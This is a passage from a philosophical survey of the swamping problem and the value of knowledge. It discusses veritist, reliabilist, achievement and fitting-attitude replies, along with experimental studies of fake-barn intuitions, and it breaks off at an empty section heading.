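A veritist who accepts both equations still has a reason to want justified beliefs. Pettigrew (2018), in *A veritist's reply to the Swamping Problem*, imagines finding a ticket in the street from a lottery with either 10 tickets or 100, with the same prize. A ticket from the smaller lottery is better news, because it has a 10 percent chance of winning instead of 1 percent. But once we know that the ticket has won, the size of the lottery no longer seems to matter. Similarly, suppose a true belief is worth 1 and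 a false one 0, and that 90 percent of justified beliefs are true but only 50 percent of unjustified ones. A justified belief then has an expected value of 0.9 and an unjustified one 0.5, and the whole difference comes from the greater chance of being true. But this veritist cannot say that justification improves a belief once its truth or falsity is settled. Most people think it does, for both true and false beliefs, so Pettigrew rejects the swamping thesis.

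Carter and Jarvis, later joined by Katherine Rubin, also object more directly, using the example of Bertie's flat, which is pleasant and well maintained. Good maintenance is valuable as a means to having a pleasant flat, and Bertie already has one. Yet a pleasant, well-maintained flat seems better than one that is merely pleasant. They say coffee is different because brewing a cup comes to an end, while keeping a flat pleasant does not. Beliefs are more like flats because people hold them for years and have to manage them as new evidence comes in, so justification might keep adding value to a belief that is already true.

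Dutant replies that owning a boat does not end either, yet the old ticket adds nothing to it. He thinks the example of the flat works only because it leaves out the dates. Maintenance today is a means to a pleasant flat *tomorrow*, which is a good not yet present. If someone were going to demolish the flat overnight, good maintenance today would add nothing to its being pleasant today. Carter and Jarvis also say that a losing ticket keeps some value until its owner learns the result. Dutant answers that it only appears to, because if someone told her the result, she would not accuse that person of destroying the ticket's value.

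These replies seem right, but once the swamping thesis specifies times, it rules out much less. It then allows justification to be valuable today because it will help someone hold on to the truth tomorrow, which is close to what Plato said. Dutant accepts this and points out that Carter and Jarvis's argument needs the extra assumption that justification is good only as a means to the truth of *that very belief* at *that very time*. Without that assumption, one can keep the swamping thesis and still say that justification adds value.

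There are reasons to make the assumption, though. If a belief is better because it will last, then stubbornness can improve it. If it is better because it leads to other true beliefs, a different problem arises, which Dutant traces to Roderick Firth. If a demon gave someone four hundred good beliefs whenever she formed a false belief about pelicans, her false beliefs would be an excellent means to truth, but they hardly seem epistemically good. Anyone who makes the assumption because of these cases has to accept that justification has no epistemic value as a means. Dutant does not find that absurd, since justification might still get value from truth in some other way, as Sylvan thinks. But for a veritist who recognises no other way, justification adds nothing to any belief, as Carter and Jarvis said.

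Carter and Jarvis thought the swamping thesis caused trouble whatever the fundamental epistemic good is. Bjelde (2020), in *All swamping, no problem*, offers evidence monism as a counterexample. This is the view that the fundamental value lies in evidence, not truth. If being supported by evidence is good in itself, the value of justification does not depend on its leading to something else, so there is nothing to swamp it. Bjelde also argues that the problem does not come only from treating justification as a means, so Sylvan's solution does not entirely avoid it. He concludes that, on a standard account of fundamental value, the swamping problem favours evidence monism over veritism.

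Evidence monism explains why the experienced traveller is better off than the guesser, but it has trouble when the evidence misleads. Suppose two jurors in different trials have equally strong evidence of guilt, and only one of the defendants is guilty. If only support by evidence matters, the juror who is wrong has a belief as good as that of the juror who is right. Veritism easily explains why the juror who is right is better off than the one who is wrong, but it has trouble explaining why he is better off than someone who reached the same verdict by tossing a coin.

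## Can veritism solve the swamping problem?

A juror who reaches a true verdict on good evidence seems better off than one who reaches it by tossing a coin. A veritist might explain this by saying that good evidence also leads to other true beliefs, either at the same time or later. Or justification might get its value from truth without being a means to it. A veritist could also deny that a means loses its value once the end is achieved. Goldman and Olsson, Pritchard, Sylvan and Pettigrew have each developed one of these ideas.

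### More true beliefs later

In *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, Goldman and Olsson (2009) compare knowledge to a good espresso from a reliable machine. If the machine stays in the kitchen, the next cup is more likely to be good than if the machine were unreliable. For this purpose, they treat knowledge as true belief from a reliable process. They think that if the process stays available, the person's next belief is more likely to be true than if the process were unreliable.

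Suppose two drivers use navigation devices, one of which is right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. Both devices have just given a correct direction, so each driver has one true belief. If each driver uses her device ten more times, the one with the better device can expect nine further true beliefs (10 × 0.9) and the other five (10 × 0.5). The driver with the better device, who knows the way, therefore has better prospects of forming true beliefs, although her present belief is no truer than the other driver's.

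*In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem* (Olsson 2009) applies this to a traveller who must choose correctly at three junctions to reach Larissa. A local man gives him the right direction at the first junction and offers to come along. If the man is right 90 percent of the time, and his errors are independent, the chance that he will be right at both remaining junctions is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. If he is only guessing, it is 25 percent. The traveller would want to know whether the man is reliable or guessing, even after being told that the first direction is correct.

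Olsson accepts that reliability does not improve a belief that is already true. But he claims that the *state* of knowing is more valuable than the state of merely believing truly, because it indicates that more true beliefs are likely to follow. He calls this indicator value and compares it to the value of a good medical test result, which is welcome as a sign of health but does not make anyone healthy.

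For knowledge to be a good sign in this way, four things must usually be true:

- The same kind of problem tends to come up again.
- A method that someone has used once tends to be available the next time.
- People tend to reuse a method that has caused them no trouble.
- A method that has been reliable tends to stay reliable.

Olsson, Tjøstheim and colleagues later returned to these assumptions in *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value Problem* (2023). All four have exceptions, since some problems arise only once in a lifetime and navigation devices break. Kvanvig therefore objects that the reply rests on contingent regularities about the future, whereas the value of knowledge should come from the nature of knowing. If someone knows the way to Larissa but will die in a few moments, she will have no future true beliefs, yet it would be strange if that made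 her knowledge no better than a guess.

Olsson answers that knowledge only has to be *normally* more valuable than true belief. Pritchard (2016), in *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, agrees, because the conclusion of the swamping argument is that knowledge is *never* more valuable than true belief, so the argument fails if knowledge usually is. But he objects that the prospect of more good coffee adds value to the machine, when the question was whether it makes *this* cup any better.

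Suppose a true belief counts for 1, a false one for 0, and each later truth a driver can expect counts in full. The totals are then:

| Driver's present belief | Truth now | Expected later truths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, from the 90 percent device | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| False, from the 90 percent device | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| True, from the 50 percent device | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| False, from the 50 percent device | 0 | 5 | 5 |

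On this count, a driver whose good device has just misled her is better off than one whose bad device has just been right. That makes sense as a way to choose a device, but it is an odd way to rank the two beliefs. Olsson points out that a mistake might lead to a dead end and discourage the driver from using her device, which would lower the 9, but the order would change only if it fell below 6.

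Two other objections suggest that the extra value belongs to the method. Erik Carlson asks about someone who has a reliable method available but did not use it this time. Olsson replies that using a method makes one more likely to use it again. That is true, but a driver who guessed correctly today and will switch on her good device tomorrow can still expect nine more truths. Joachim Horvath asks what would happen if a person who knows something by sight had got the same true belief unreliably. The smallest change that would bring this about would not affect her eyesight. If she had listened to a bad informant just this once, for example, she could still expect about as many true beliefs in the future.

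Goldman prefers another solution, which he and Olsson call value autonomization. When things of one type regularly lead to something good, people come to value the type for itself, and each instance inherits the value. Good motives, for example, usually lead to good actions, and we think well of a kind motive even when nothing comes of it. Reliably formed beliefs could similarly acquire a value of their own because they are usually true. Pritchard replies that a miser also comes to value money for itself, but this doesn't make money good for its own sake. He thinks the moral case is different because what is morally good is good outright, whereas a veritist may hold only that truth is good by epistemic standards. Goldman has explained why people might *think* knowledge is better than true belief, but a veritist needs a further reason to think they are right.

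Reliabilists who want the belief itself to be better might follow Goldberg's *A novel Process Reliabilist response to the Swamping Problem*, which appeals to the modal properties of reliably formed beliefs. These properties concern what could or would have been the case, so they need not depend on how often anyone will use the process again.

### More true beliefs now

Pritchard also looks for additional truths, but among the beliefs the knower already has. The experienced traveller believes truly that the left-hand road leads to Larissa, and has other true beliefs that support this one, such as that he took the road last year and that it passes a certain farm. The guesser need not have any of these. The comparison with coffee fails here, because choosing the reliably made cup does not get anyone a second one. A veritist can therefore prefer knowledge to true belief on the grounds that knowledge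 brings more truth.

Sosa (2021), in *On Veritism. Pritchard’s Defense*, objects that some justified beliefs do not rest on other beliefs. Many epistemologists think justification has to start somewhere, perhaps with beliefs about one's own present experience. If such a belief is justified without support from other beliefs, its justification does not seem to bring any further truths with it. Sosa adds the case of a brain in a vat, which a computer feeds illusions of an ordinary life. The brain might have a belief that is highly justified by its apparent perceptions but true only by accident. The supporting beliefs would then be false, so the justification would have brought in no further truths.

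Pritchard replies that he was not talking about what a belief rests on. Even if some knowledge is basic, resting on nothing else, he says that a person needs additional true beliefs to have it that she would not need merely to believe the same thing truly. He does not say what these beliefs are. Perhaps someone who knows that she is in pain must also have some true beliefs about what pain is, but anyone who can believe that she is in pain would seem to need those too. His reply also concerns only knowledge. The brain in the vat does not know what it is accidentally right about, so its case remains a counterexample to his original claim, which was about *justified* true belief.

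There is a further difficulty even when the knower has more true beliefs, because the guesser could catch up. Suppose he also guesses, correctly, that the road passes a certain farm, and goes on guessing until he has as many true beliefs about the road as the experienced traveller. Still, only the traveller knows the way; the guesser has been extraordinarily lucky. In an example of Sosa's, Big Brother brainwashes people into believing everything in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Sosa thinks something has gone wrong epistemically even if every word of it is true.

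Pritchard agrees that something is missing. A person who woke up with all those beliefs would be better off in one way, but she would have no idea why she held them. She should try to verify them, and the truths she learned in doing so would give her a better grip on reality. Pritchard can consistently say this because he never meant that veritists should simply count true beliefs. But if the number of truths doesn't determine how good her epistemic position is, the fact that knowledge brings additional truths is not enough to explain its value. The veritist also has to explain what a better grip on reality is without making it a second fundamental good.

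Pritchard also replies that the claims that generate the swamping problem are about *epistemic* value, so they show at most that knowledge is no better epistemically than true belief. Knowledge may still be better overall, perhaps because it is useful, an achievement or part of a flourishing life. Goldman had said that a theory of knowledge is in trouble if it is incompatible with knowledge having extra value, and Pritchard points out that veritism is compatible with this.

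Sosa objects that we can ask the question about epistemic value alone, and that much of the problem then remains. The strength of this objection depends on how sure we are that knowledge is *epistemically* better than mere true belief. Someone who works through a proof seems to be doing better, as an inquirer, than someone who believes the theorem for a reason unrelated to its truth, even if neither will ever use it. Pritchard can say that we are admiring an achievement, as we might admire a good shot in archery. This reply is consistent, and I doubt that any example could refute it, because each side can describe any example in its own terms. But the veritist still has to explain away a very common judgement about what makes a belief a good one.

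### Fitting ways of valuing truth

Sylvan denies that everything else is good only as a means to truth, and he takes his alternative from the ethicist Thomas Hurka. Philosophers who think that what ultimately matters is the good in people's lives, such as pleasure, have trouble explaining why virtue is good in itself. Hurka answers that if something is good, loving it is good too. Sylvan calls the general version Hurka's principle: when something has non-instrumental value, fitting ways of valuing it also have non-instrumental value, which comes from the value of the thing itself.

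Moore's example of appreciating beauty fits this well. Appreciation gets its value from beauty but is not a means to it, so it does not become pointless once a beautiful painting exists. The painting has to exist for anyone to appreciate it.

Sylvan extends the principle to actions that manifest a fitting way of valuing something. Suppose Alice and Beatrice do the same beneficent thing, Alice because she values beneficence and Beatrice as a publicity stunt. Alice's act is better because it manifests her concern for beneficence. If the value of beneficence swamped the value of caring about it, the two acts would be equally good. Sylvan argues that a true belief can similarly be better because it manifests respect for accuracy. A coffee machine's reliability doesn't make a good cup of coffee better, because the machine has no such respect for good coffee.

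Respect for accuracy may sound too lofty for ordinary beliefs, but Sylvan uses "valuing" very broadly. It doesn't require any special feeling, or even a thought about truth. Huckleberry Finn shows proper regard for the runaway slave Jim by helping him, although he believes that he is doing wrong. In the same way, a person can value accuracy simply by being sensitive to evidence. Sylvan distinguishes four ways of doing so, from the least fitting to the most:

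- A person's belief is coherent if it manifests a disposition to believe only what is likely given her other beliefs.
- It is rational if it manifests a disposition to believe only what is likely given how things seem to her.
- It is justified if it manifests a disposition to believe only what is objectively likely given the facts available to her.
- It is knowledge if, in addition, its truth manifests that last disposition.

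An example about presents shows how Sylvan can explain why knowledge is better than justified true belief, as well as why it is better than a guess. Doris hears from a reliable source that her friend likes the films of Nicolas Roeg, so she buys him *The Man Who Fell to Earth*. The source is wrong, but the present succeeds because the friend has recently become obsessed with David Bowie, who is in the film. Elise buys him the same film because she knows he loves Bowie. Both women act out of friendship and both succeed, but only Elise succeeds *because* of her sensitivity to what he likes. Doris resembles Smith, whose justified belief about the coins was true by luck.

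A critic might say that a painter's love of beauty doesn't make her painting more beautiful. Sylvan answers that the painting is only a product of that love, whereas the choices she makes while painting manifest it and are more admirable than lucky ones. His solution therefore depends on whether a belief is more like a painting or a painter's choice. Sosa also thinks this question is crucial. If beliefs are like maps, a true belief is no better for being formed competently, since a map can be just as accurate when the mapmaker was guessing. But Sosa takes beliefs to be attempts to get something right, and an attempt that succeeds through competence is better than one that succeeds by luck. Comparing beliefs to attempts seems better, at least for beliefs that a person would give up if the evidence changed, because her sensitivity to evidence is then part of how she holds them.

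Sjölin Wirling raises a more serious problem. Like Sosa and Pritchard, Sylvan wants to treat the epistemic as an insulated domain, so that truth can be good by epistemic standards whether or not it has any value outside them. He therefore needs a version of Hurka's principle for value within a domain, and Sjölin Wirling argues that no such version is plausible. Her example is torture, treated as a domain whose fundamental "good" is unbearable suffering. Practising a technique clearly has instrumental value in that domain, because it makes the torturer more effective. But the principle also seems to imply that taking pleasure in the victim's suffering is good for its own sake by that domain's standards, which is hard to make sense of.

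She thinks this is because a means only has to be effective, whether or not its end is worth anything. A fitting attitude is different, because saying that it is fitting to value something means that there is real reason to value it. Sylvan's principle looks plausible when applied to beauty because most people already think beauty is really good. Some communities have their own norms about what to admire. A conservative religious group may prize chastity, for example, but its members think chastity is good outright, not merely by the group's standards.

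Sylvan has a partial reply. He considers the objection that his principle implies that loving the rules of grammar is grammatically good, and answers that domains call for different responses and love is not a fitting one *within* grammar. In the epistemic domain, we criticise people who believe whatever comforts them, which suggests that respect for accuracy is fitting there. However, Sjölin Wirling can ask whether we would criticise them if we thought truth did not matter at all outside epistemology.

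Saying that truth has only instrumental value outside the epistemic domain would not help much. It would then be fitting to value truth as a means to other things, but Sylvan needs it to be fitting to value truth for its own sake. The veritist would also be taking a position on what truth is worth outside epistemology, which insulation was supposed to make unnecessary. Sjölin Wirling concludes that veritists who want Sylvan's solution should give up insulation. That seems acceptable for veritists who already think that truth matters, but they must then explain why so many truths seem not to matter at all.

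### Chance and attitudes to risk

In *Veritism, Epistemic Risk, and the Swamping Problem* (2019), Pettigrew offers a solution for veritists who accept reliabilism or a similar view, on which justified beliefs are likely to be true. On such a view, saying that justification adds nothing to a true belief means that once a belief is true, its value does not depend on how likely it was to be true. This is an instance of what H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley call Chance Neutrality, the principle that once we know how a chance process turned out, its chances do not affect the value of the outcome.

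Chance Neutrality sounds obvious, but it has a surprising consequence when we combine it with two other principles. One, which Pettigrew calls Desirability, is that the value of a situation is the average value of the ways it might turn out, weighted by how likely one thinks each of them is. The other, David Lewis's Principal Principle, is that someone who knows the objective chance of an outcome should be exactly that confident of it. Take a gamble with a known chance α of winning. By these two principles its value is

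αV(winning, when the chance was α) + (1 − α)V(losing, when the chance was α).

Chance Neutrality lets us drop the references to the chance, which leaves

αV(winning) + (1 − α)V(losing).

In other words, a gamble must be worth exactly the average of its prizes, weighted by their chances. This is called Linearity, and many people's preferences violate it. The best-known case comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Someone will draw one of a hundred tickets, and the prize depends on which option one has chosen:

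| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| B | £1 million | £5 million | £0 |
| C | £0 | £1 million | £1 million |
| D | £0 | £5 million | £0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A guarantees them a million, but prefer D to C, because neither C nor D guarantees anything. By Linearity, preferring A to B means that 0.11V(£1 million) is greater than 0.10V(£5 million) + 0.01V(£0), while preferring D to C means that it is smaller. No way of valuing the three prizes makes both true, even if the fifth million matters less than the first. If these preferences are nevertheless rational, we must reject one of the principles behind Linearity, and Stefánsson and Bradley reject Chance Neutrality.

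Pettigrew adapts a theory from the philosopher Lara Buchak to say how much chances matter. In this theory, a function *r* represents a person's attitude to risk. If she is averse to risk, *r* makes the chance of the better outcome count for less. Suppose she values money in proportion to its amount, and *r*(x) = x³. In a fair coin toss for £100 or nothing, the one-half chance of winning then counts as one eighth, so the toss is worth £12.50 to her and she will prefer a certain £20. On Pettigrew's version of the theory, this is because £100 won on the toss is worth only £25 to her, given that she might have ended up with nothing.

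He then treats a belief as a gamble on the truth. Let *R* be the value of a true belief that was certain to be true, and *W* the value of a false belief that was certain to be false. If a belief had a chance α of being true, its value is

*r*(α)*R*/α if it is true, and

(1 − *r*(α))*W*/(1 − α) if it is false.

Pettigrew shows that if *R* is greater than *W* and *W* is greater than 0, some attitudes to risk give the results we wanted. One family of them is *r*(x) = (ax + 1 − a)x, where a is between 0 and (*R* − *W*)/*R*. With *R* = 10, *W* = 2 and a = 0.5, for example, the values are:

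| Chance that the belief would be true | Value if true | Value if false |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| 50 percent | 7.5 | 2.5 |

True beliefs are better than false ones, and justification improves both. The veritist can still say that truth is the only fundamental source of value, just as money is the only fundamental source of a lottery ticket's value. But Pettigrew shows only that it is *permissible* to value knowledge or justified belief in this way. Someone who is neutral about risk, or enjoys it, will see no advantage in a justified true belief over a lucky one, and will not be mistaken.

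The result about false beliefs also depends on giving them positive value, which veritists usually don't do. If we subtract 4 from both *R* and *W*, they become 6 and −2. This changes none of the person's preferences between gambles, because it lowers the value of every gamble by the same amount. But the false belief that had a 90 percent chance of being true is now worth −2.9, and the one that had a 50 percent chance is worth −2.5, so justification now makes a false belief worse. The result about true beliefs still holds as long as *R* remains positive.

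The step from risk aversion to the failure of Chance Neutrality has a deeper problem. Buchak keeps Chance Neutrality and gives up Desirability. On her version, £100 is worth the same however one came by it, and the risk lowers the value of the gamble as a whole. Pettigrew's version gives the gamble the same overall value as hers, so we cannot use Allais's example to decide between them. A defender of the swamping argument can accept that it is rational to avoid risk, side with Buchak, and say that a winning ticket is worth the prize whatever its chances were. Pettigrew has shown that a veritist can consistently reject this claim, but not that anyone must reject it.

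### How much of veritism is left?

Goldman and Olsson's appeal to future truths and Pritchard's two replies are all consistent with veritism, since each gives fundamental epistemic value only to true beliefs. But none of them makes a true belief epistemically better for being knowledge. The person who knows may have more true beliefs, better prospects, or something of practical or ethical value, but the belief itself is no better epistemically. Pettigrew also keeps truth as the only fundamental source of value, and on his account the belief itself is better. But its value then depends on its chance of being true and on someone's attitude to risk, as well as on whether it is true.

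Value autonomization and Sylvan's solution move closer to pluralism, because they make reliably formed or justified belief good for its own sake. Sylvan accepts much the same final goods as Greco, though he denies that knowledge and justified belief are fundamental goods. His account comes closest to explaining what the coin-tossing juror lacks, but if Sjölin Wirling is right, it requires that truth be worth caring about outside epistemology too. A veritist who rejects that condition and holds that only means to truth have derivative value will find it harder to resist adding other fundamental goods.

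## Is knowledge good for its own sake?

If truth cannot explain why the experienced traveller is better off than the guesser, one answer is that knowing the way is a further good in itself. One argument for this view starts from how people conduct inquiries, and another from the value of achievements.

### When an inquiry is finished

If truth were the goal of inquiry, an inquirer could stop as soon as she believed the truth, even if she had only guessed it. But a good inquirer carries on until she knows. Alan Millar and Christoph Kelp, drawing on Timothy Williamson, conclude that the goal is knowledge, because knowledge is what properly ends an inquiry. Pritchard notes in *Understanding and veritism* that both mean a kind of knowledge that supports understanding.

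Pritchard answers with the example of a chef who wants to produce delicious food. She would be a poor chef if she didn't taste the food as she cooked, but she tastes it to check that it is delicious, and nobody would infer that tasting delicious food is her real goal. In the same way, Pritchard says, people want to know the truth because they care about the truth, and knowing is how they make sure they have it.

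The comparison with the chef explains why someone who cared only about truth would not stop at a guess. A lucky true belief and an unlucky false one can look the same to the person who has them, so she has to check. But the comparison doesn't show that knowledge matters only as a check. Suppose a colleague the chef trusts completely tells her that the soup is perfect. If she sends it out untasted, we can conclude that she only wanted good soup. We can't run this test on an inquirer, because when someone trustworthy tells her that her belief is true, she ordinarily comes to know it. Since she gets good assurance of the truth and knowledge together, we can't tell from when she stops inquiring whether she wanted truth or knowledge.

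Kelp's examples avoid this difficulty because the reader knows more than the inquirer does. *A defense of the veritist account of the goal of inquiry* (Hu, 2023) describes two of them. In the first, an employer gives a geologist two weeks to find out whether a mine still contains diamonds. After a day her team finds stones that pass every available test, and she goes home. The stones are fakes that the seller planted and that no current test can detect, but there are real diamonds elsewhere in the mine that nobody knows about. The geologist's belief is therefore justified and true, but an employer who learned about the fakes could insist that she go back to work. On Kelp's view, reaching the aim of an activity releases people from their commitments to pursue it, so the geologist's aim must have been more than a justified true belief.

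Hu changes the story so that the stones are real and the news that they are fake is a lie, spread by a seller who has decided to keep the mine. The geologist never hears the lie, so she knows there are diamonds. Her employer has heard it, however, and could still reasonably send her back. According to Hu, she owes him evidence good enough to convince him, and she can still owe it after her own inquiry has succeeded. That seems right, and it means we can learn little about the goal of inquiry from the contract. In Kelp's favor, if the geologist were inquiring only for herself, it would be natural to say that she had found out about the diamonds in Hu's version but not in Kelp's. But a veritist can agree that finding out means coming to know, and ask why finding out matters.

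In Kelp's other example, a prison warder is investigating a tip that an inmate has drugs. She finds white powder under one man's bed and he confesses, so she concludes that somebody in the prison has drugs. She is right, but only because a different inmate has some. Later she learns that the powder is harmless and the confession false, and she resumes her search. Kelp says she has made progress, because she has exposed misleading evidence and can cross off a suspect. Nobody can make progress towards a goal they have already reached, so the true belief she had at the start was not her goal.

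Hu replies that the warder is no nearer to knowledge either, because she has lost her justification for thinking that anyone has drugs. If she then cleared 70 of 100 inmates, she might wrongly conclude that nobody does. This reply is not very convincing, because a walker who turns back from a dead end makes progress even though she is getting further from her destination. Hu's positive account is better. Inquiring into a question usually includes inquiring into whether one's evidence is any good, and the warder has exchanged a false belief about her evidence for a true one. Hu adds that true beliefs about the evidence are worth having for their own sake, not just as a means to answering the main question.

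This lets the veritist explain the warder's progress, but it has the same weakness as Pritchard's appeal to additional truths in the swamping problem. A second warder might correctly guess both that someone has drugs and which evidence to trust. On Hu's account, this warder's inquiry would be a complete success, but it is hard to believe that she has nothing left to do.

Pritchard suggests asking what an intellectually virtuous inquirer would want. Greco thinks such a person would value knowledge for its own sake, while Pritchard thinks she would value it because she loves truth. Since she would behave the same in either case, her example doesn't settle the question.

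### Knowledge as an achievement

The second argument starts from a comparison with archery. An archer's shot can be skilful and hit the target without hitting it *because* it was skilful. For example, if one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, its success is due to the wind. Success through ability is an achievement, and many people think achievements are valuable for their own sake in a way that lucky successes are not. According to Sosa and Greco, knowledge is an achievement of this kind, a belief that is true because of the believer's intellectual ability. Wayne Riggs similarly emphasises the credit a person deserves for getting things right.

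On this account, the man guessing the way to Larissa has a true belief but no achievement. Gettier's job applicant, Smith, reasons competently and is right about the coins, but he isn't right *because* he reasoned competently. If the account is correct, it therefore solves all three value problems, including why knowledge is better in kind than anything short of it.

An obvious objection is that some achievements are trivial and others are wicked. Tying one's shoelaces is a success through ability, and so is a well-planned burglary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the value of knowledge gives two replies. The first is that every achievement has some final value *as an achievement*, though its other features can make its overall value tiny or negative. The second is that achievements are good by nature even though some are not good, just as pleasure might be good by nature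 even though some pleasures are bad. The first reply is plausible for the burglary, which people can admire while wishing it had failed, but harder to accept for a murder. The second avoids this problem and is enough for the argument, which needs only the claim that knowledge is generally better than a lucky guess.

Pritchard's objection is more serious. As in his reply to the swamping problem, he denies that the value of skilful success is epistemic. A chef would be disappointed if delicious food appeared by magic, because she wants to produce it through her own skill. Her skill has culinary value because it leads to delicious food, but it also has the value that skill has in any activity, which is not culinary. Similarly, an inquirer's skill has epistemic value because it leads to truth, and any further value it has belongs to achievements in general. On this view, knowledge could be good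 for its own sake without being a final *epistemic* good, and veritism would be unaffected.

Sosa answers that competence is part of what a judgement aims at. In his example, a quiz contestant is trying to say the right answer, so a lucky guess gives her all she wanted. An oncologist making a diagnosis is trying to get it right through competence, so if she gets it right by luck, she has partly failed. If judgements have this aim, competence counts by the standards of judgement itself, not only because we admire skill in general.

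This describes well how we assess oncologists, but it may not explain why we assess them that way. The patient wants a correct diagnosis, and we want competent oncologists because guesses about cancer are usually wrong. A veritist can say that doctors aim at competence for the same reason. The example supports Sosa only if we still think less of the lucky diagnosis after setting aside the danger to this patient and future ones. Many people do, but they may be admiring skill, as Pritchard says.

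### The brainwashed encyclopaedia reader

In Sosa's example, Big Brother brainwashes people into believing a wholly true encyclopaedia, so those beliefs are in no danger of being false. The brainwashing promotes truth very effectively, so it would be hard to say what is epistemically wrong with it if epistemic goods were good only because they promote truth.

Pritchard first considers a different case, in which people could come to *know* everything in the encyclopaedia by clicking their fingers. He thinks this would be very desirable, even from a purely epistemic point of view, but they might understand little of what they had learned. Someone who wants to understand neuroscience does better to study it than to memorise a textbook. Pritchard also doubts that the brainwashed person would really believe all these claims, since they would appear in her mind from nowhere. Even if she did believe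 them, she would have no idea why.

This explains part of what is wrong, but Big Brother could fix that part. Suppose he also implants a true account of the evidence for each entry and of how the entries fit together. His victim is no longer puzzled by her beliefs and can explain them as well as any scholar. But her beliefs are still not sensitive to whether they are true. If the encyclopaedia had been full of errors, he would have made her believe the errors just as firmly. A veritist can object that he might implant falsehoods tomorrow, but that objection no longer applies if he dies tonight, and something still seems to be missing from the way she holds her beliefs.

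Pritchard thinks Sosa must either accept pluralism, on which competence is good independently of truth, or agree with veritists that competence is good because of its relation to truth. The second option concedes less than it seems to, because the value of competent belief could come from truth without competent belief being a *means* to truth, as Sylvan's solution to the swamping problem shows. The example therefore counts against Pritchard's version of veritism, which treats all epistemic goods except true belief as instrumental, but not against Sylvan's.

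### Barns that are not barns

The achievement argument also requires that knowledge be an achievement. The best-known challenge to this is an example that Alvin Goldman published in 1976 and credits to Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through the country, sees a barn in good light and believes that it is a barn. He is right, but he is unaware that the area is full of barn façades, which look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to be looking at the only real barn. Many philosophers say that he doesn't know it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a façade.

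Pritchard compares Henry with an archer who hits a target without interference from the wind. Unknown to her, force fields protect all the other targets on the range, and she happened to choose the only unprotected one. She was lucky, but hitting the target still seems to be her achievement. If so, Henry's true belief should be his achievement too, and if he lacks knowledge, knowledge must be something more than achievement.

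Greco replies that abilities are relative to surroundings, and that Henry lacks the ability to recognise barns in a place like this. Sosa used to say that Henry has "animal knowledge", a belief that is true because of ability, but not "reflective knowledge", which also requires competence in judging whether one's ability can be trusted in the circumstances. *Kornblith versus Sosa on grades of knowledge* defends this distinction against Hilary Kornblith, who objects that Sosa has no good reason to grant Henry one kind of knowledge and not the other. But according to *Epistemic deferral, gnoseology, and intellectual ethics*, Sosa had changed his mind by 2021 and held that reflective knowledge can rest on default assumptions, so Henry does not lack it. Others say that Henry knows.

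Psychologists and philosophers have tested what people outside philosophy say. Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues (2014), in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, recruited 234 people in public places in New Jersey and New York. Their story was about Gerald, who drives with his son through an area where a tornado has destroyed most of the houses and the townspeople have put up façades. He correctly points out a cow and a real house. Some participants rated whether he knew he had seen a cow, and others whether he knew he had seen a house, from 0 ("doesn't know") to 6 ("knows"). Among the 169 who passed the comprehension questions, the average ratings were:

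| What Gerald had seen before | He knows he saw a cow | He knows he saw a house |
|---|---|---|
| No façades yet | 5.05 | 4.11 |
| Many façades | 5.19 | 4.51 |

People were therefore less willing to say that Gerald knew about the house, but their average rating was still well above the midpoint of 3. The rating was no lower when Gerald had already passed many façades.

*Knowledge and Luck* (Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw, 2015) used a simpler question. Its 135 online participants read about Darrel, an ecologist who sees what he takes to be a red speckled ground squirrel, and chose whether he "knows" or "only believes" that there is one in the area. When nothing threatened to mislead him, 81 percent said he knew. When similar-looking prairie dogs had invaded the area but he was looking at a squirrel, 67 percent said he knew, and the difference was not statistically significant. When he was looking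 at a prairie dog, only 16 percent said he knew.

A much larger study by Hall, Schmidt and colleagues, *Registered Replication Report* (2024), did find a difference. They gave Darrel's story and two others, including Gerald's, to more than 4,700 people in 19 countries and regions. The odds that a participant would ascribe knowledge were 1.86 times as high in the ordinary cases as in the lucky ones. The two studies' results are compatible. The gap between 81 and 67 percent in the smaller study corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2, but that study had too few participants to establish a difference. This kind of luck makes people somewhat less willing to ascribe knowledge, but most of Turri and colleagues' participants still ascribed it. Professional philosophers may respond similarly, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann in which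 most of them also ascribed knowledge in such a case.

These results help the achievement account, because if Henry knows, his case is not one of achievement without knowledge. Turri (2017), in *Knowledge attributions in iterated fake barn cases*, adds support by finding that people tend to ascribe knowledge even in stories where fakes have repeatedly fooled the person, and that their answers seem to depend on how much ability they think the person has.

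But participants may not use "know" as philosophers do. Bergenholtz, Busch and Praëm (2021), in *Further Insights on Fake-Barn Cases and Intuition Variation*, found that 65.8 percent of 348 people said that Gerald knew he had seen a house. They also asked 225 people whether he knew he had seen *more than one* real house, and 29.3 percent said yes, although all the earlier houses in the story were façades. Some of these people may have meant only that Gerald felt sure. If so, some of the answers about the real house may also not be about knowledge in the sense that requires what is known to be true.

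The experiments also leave the question of value open. No participant was asked whether Gerald's belief was better than a lucky guess, or better than the same belief in a county without façades. These surveys about the word "know" bear on whether knowledge is a kind of achievement, but they cannot show whether achievements are good for their own sake, or whether that goodness is epistemic.

### Asking the way in Chicago

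Jennifer Lackey's example presents the opposite problem, knowledge without much achievement. A visitor arrives at the train station in Chicago and asks the first adult she sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The stranger knows the city well and tells her the way. Most people would say that the visitor now knows the way, and if she doesn't, people know far less than they think, because so many of their beliefs come from others. But her belief seems to be true mainly because of the stranger's abilities, not hers. She deserves a little credit, since she wouldn't have asked just anyone or believed just anything, but perhaps not enough for the success to count as her achievement.

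A defender of the achievement account could say that the success belongs to both of them. A footballer who taps in a perfect cross has still scored, although her teammate contributed more. This may save the claim that the visitor's knowledge is an achievement, but an achievement that takes so little effort is about as impressive as tying a shoelace, and it probably does not make her belief much better than a correct guess. If an achievement has to be more impressive than that, much ordinary knowledge is not an achievement. So the argument works best for knowledge that people gain largely through their own abilities, for example by working out a difficult proof or making a good diagnosis.

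### Does excluding luck add anything?

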